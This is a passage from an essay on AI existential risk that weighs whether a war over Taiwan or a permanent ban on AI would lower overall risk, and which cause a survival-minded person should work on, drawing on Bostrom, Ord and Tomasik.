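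This works only if the country's industry survives. Nobody bombed the factories of the Manhattan Project, but an American air raid on Tokyo in April 1945 burned down a laboratory where Japanese physicists were trying to enrich uranium. For AI, the effect probably reverses at about the point where a war destroys Taiwan's chip plants. Three years without new chips would delay AI development by about two years, according to the estimate above, and a national project using all of America's chips might make up much of that time. If the war also destroyed American power grids and data centres, no amount of military spending could prevent a long delay.

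Even a war that delayed AI could leave it more dangerous. Suppose a war over Taiwan delays superintelligence by two years, and safety research continues to lower the risk from AI by 1 percentage point a year. The delay then lowers the risk by 2 points, for example from 50% to 48%. But if hostility after the war led governments to race, and the risks they took added 5 points, the final risk would be 53%. Nobody has measured how much risk a race adds, but a small increase would be enough to cancel the benefit of a short delay.

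### Survival under a permanent ban

A worldwide regime that permanently prevented AI would eliminate the risk from AI, but Bostrom and Ord would still count such a regime as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. One of his examples is a religious or ecological world government that uses advanced surveillance to stay in power and permanently stops technological progress. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) reports that Ord's definition covers extinction and any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

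Both definitions depend on permanence. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be horrible but not an existential catastrophe, because humanity could eventually recover. In 2002 he thought a permanent halt to progress was much less likely than sudden extinction.

Whether such a regime would be better than taking the risk of AI depends on how its value compares with the alternatives. Let extinction count as 0, a good future with AI as 1, and life under the regime as *v*. If AI has a probability *p* of causing extinction and otherwise leads to the good future, the regime is better only if

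*v* > 1 − *p*.

Life under the regime would have to be worth more than 90% as much as the good future at Ord's 10% risk from AI, and more than half as much at McAleese's 50%. If life under the regime were worse than not existing, *v* would be negative and even certain extinction would be preferable.

People who think survival is better can answer that tyranny, unlike extinction, might end. A regime that refused to build AGI would also give up the best known means of lasting for ever. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it eventually falls, and that its successors then face a 10% risk from AI. Even if life under the regime counted for nothing, the prospect would be worth 0.72 (80% × 90%). That is better than an immediate gamble on AI at 50% risk, but worse than one at 10%.

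They can add that oppressed people's lives have value. Most people who lived under Stalin or Mao went on working, making friends and raising children, and few would have preferred everyone to be dead. Bostrom's definition treats even a comfortable society as a catastrophe if it permanently gives up most of what technology could achieve, but someone who does not value that potential so highly has no reason to agree.

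This reply is strong for a regime without AGI but weak for one that uses AGI to keep power, because such a regime would be much less likely to fall. Even under a permanent ban on AI, humanity would survive for about a million years on average, at Ord's rate for natural risks. If a regime banned AI for a century and then built it, its rulers could give the system their own values. Bostrom counts a world permanently shaped by the aims of a small group as another kind of existential catastrophe.

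### Choosing what to work on

Ord estimates the existential risk this century at about 10% from AI, 0.1% from nuclear war and 0.0001% from asteroids and comets. Reducing the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9% would therefore do as much for humanity's survival as removing the whole direct risk from nuclear war. Someone who cares mainly about survival and has no special skills in either field should probably work on AI.

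The comparison changes if war makes AI more dangerous. In the example above, a war over Taiwan would raise the risk from AI by a net 3 points. If AGI is four years away, the war has about a 15% chance of coming first, so preventing it would lower the expected risk from AI by about 0.45 points, more than four times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. If AGI is 24 years away, the chance of war coming first is about 51%, and preventing it would lower the expected risk by about 1.5 points. The 5-point effect of a race is a guess, but it gives diplomats and arms-control specialists good reason to stay in their field even if AI worries them most.

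Asteroid defence does much less to reduce the danger from AI. Its benefits come from preventing impacts. That may be reason enough for an astronomer who can find dangerous objects cheaply to look for them.

Tomasik would rather people worked on cooperation on AGI, because it addresses the problem more directly and receives less money than preventing other catastrophes. He does not support shelters and other recovery measures, since they would not prevent the conflict a disaster causes and might make people less careful to avoid disasters. In a note added in 2015, he also withdrew his support for reducing extinction risks other than AI, because a surviving civilisation might spread suffering through space. People who value humanity's survival for its own sake have no reason to do the same, and for them, helping survivors recover is worthwhile.

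Nobody should welcome a catastrophe because it might delay AI. Tomasik himself says that even if catastrophes improved the far future, people should still oppose them and look for ways to improve it without harming others.
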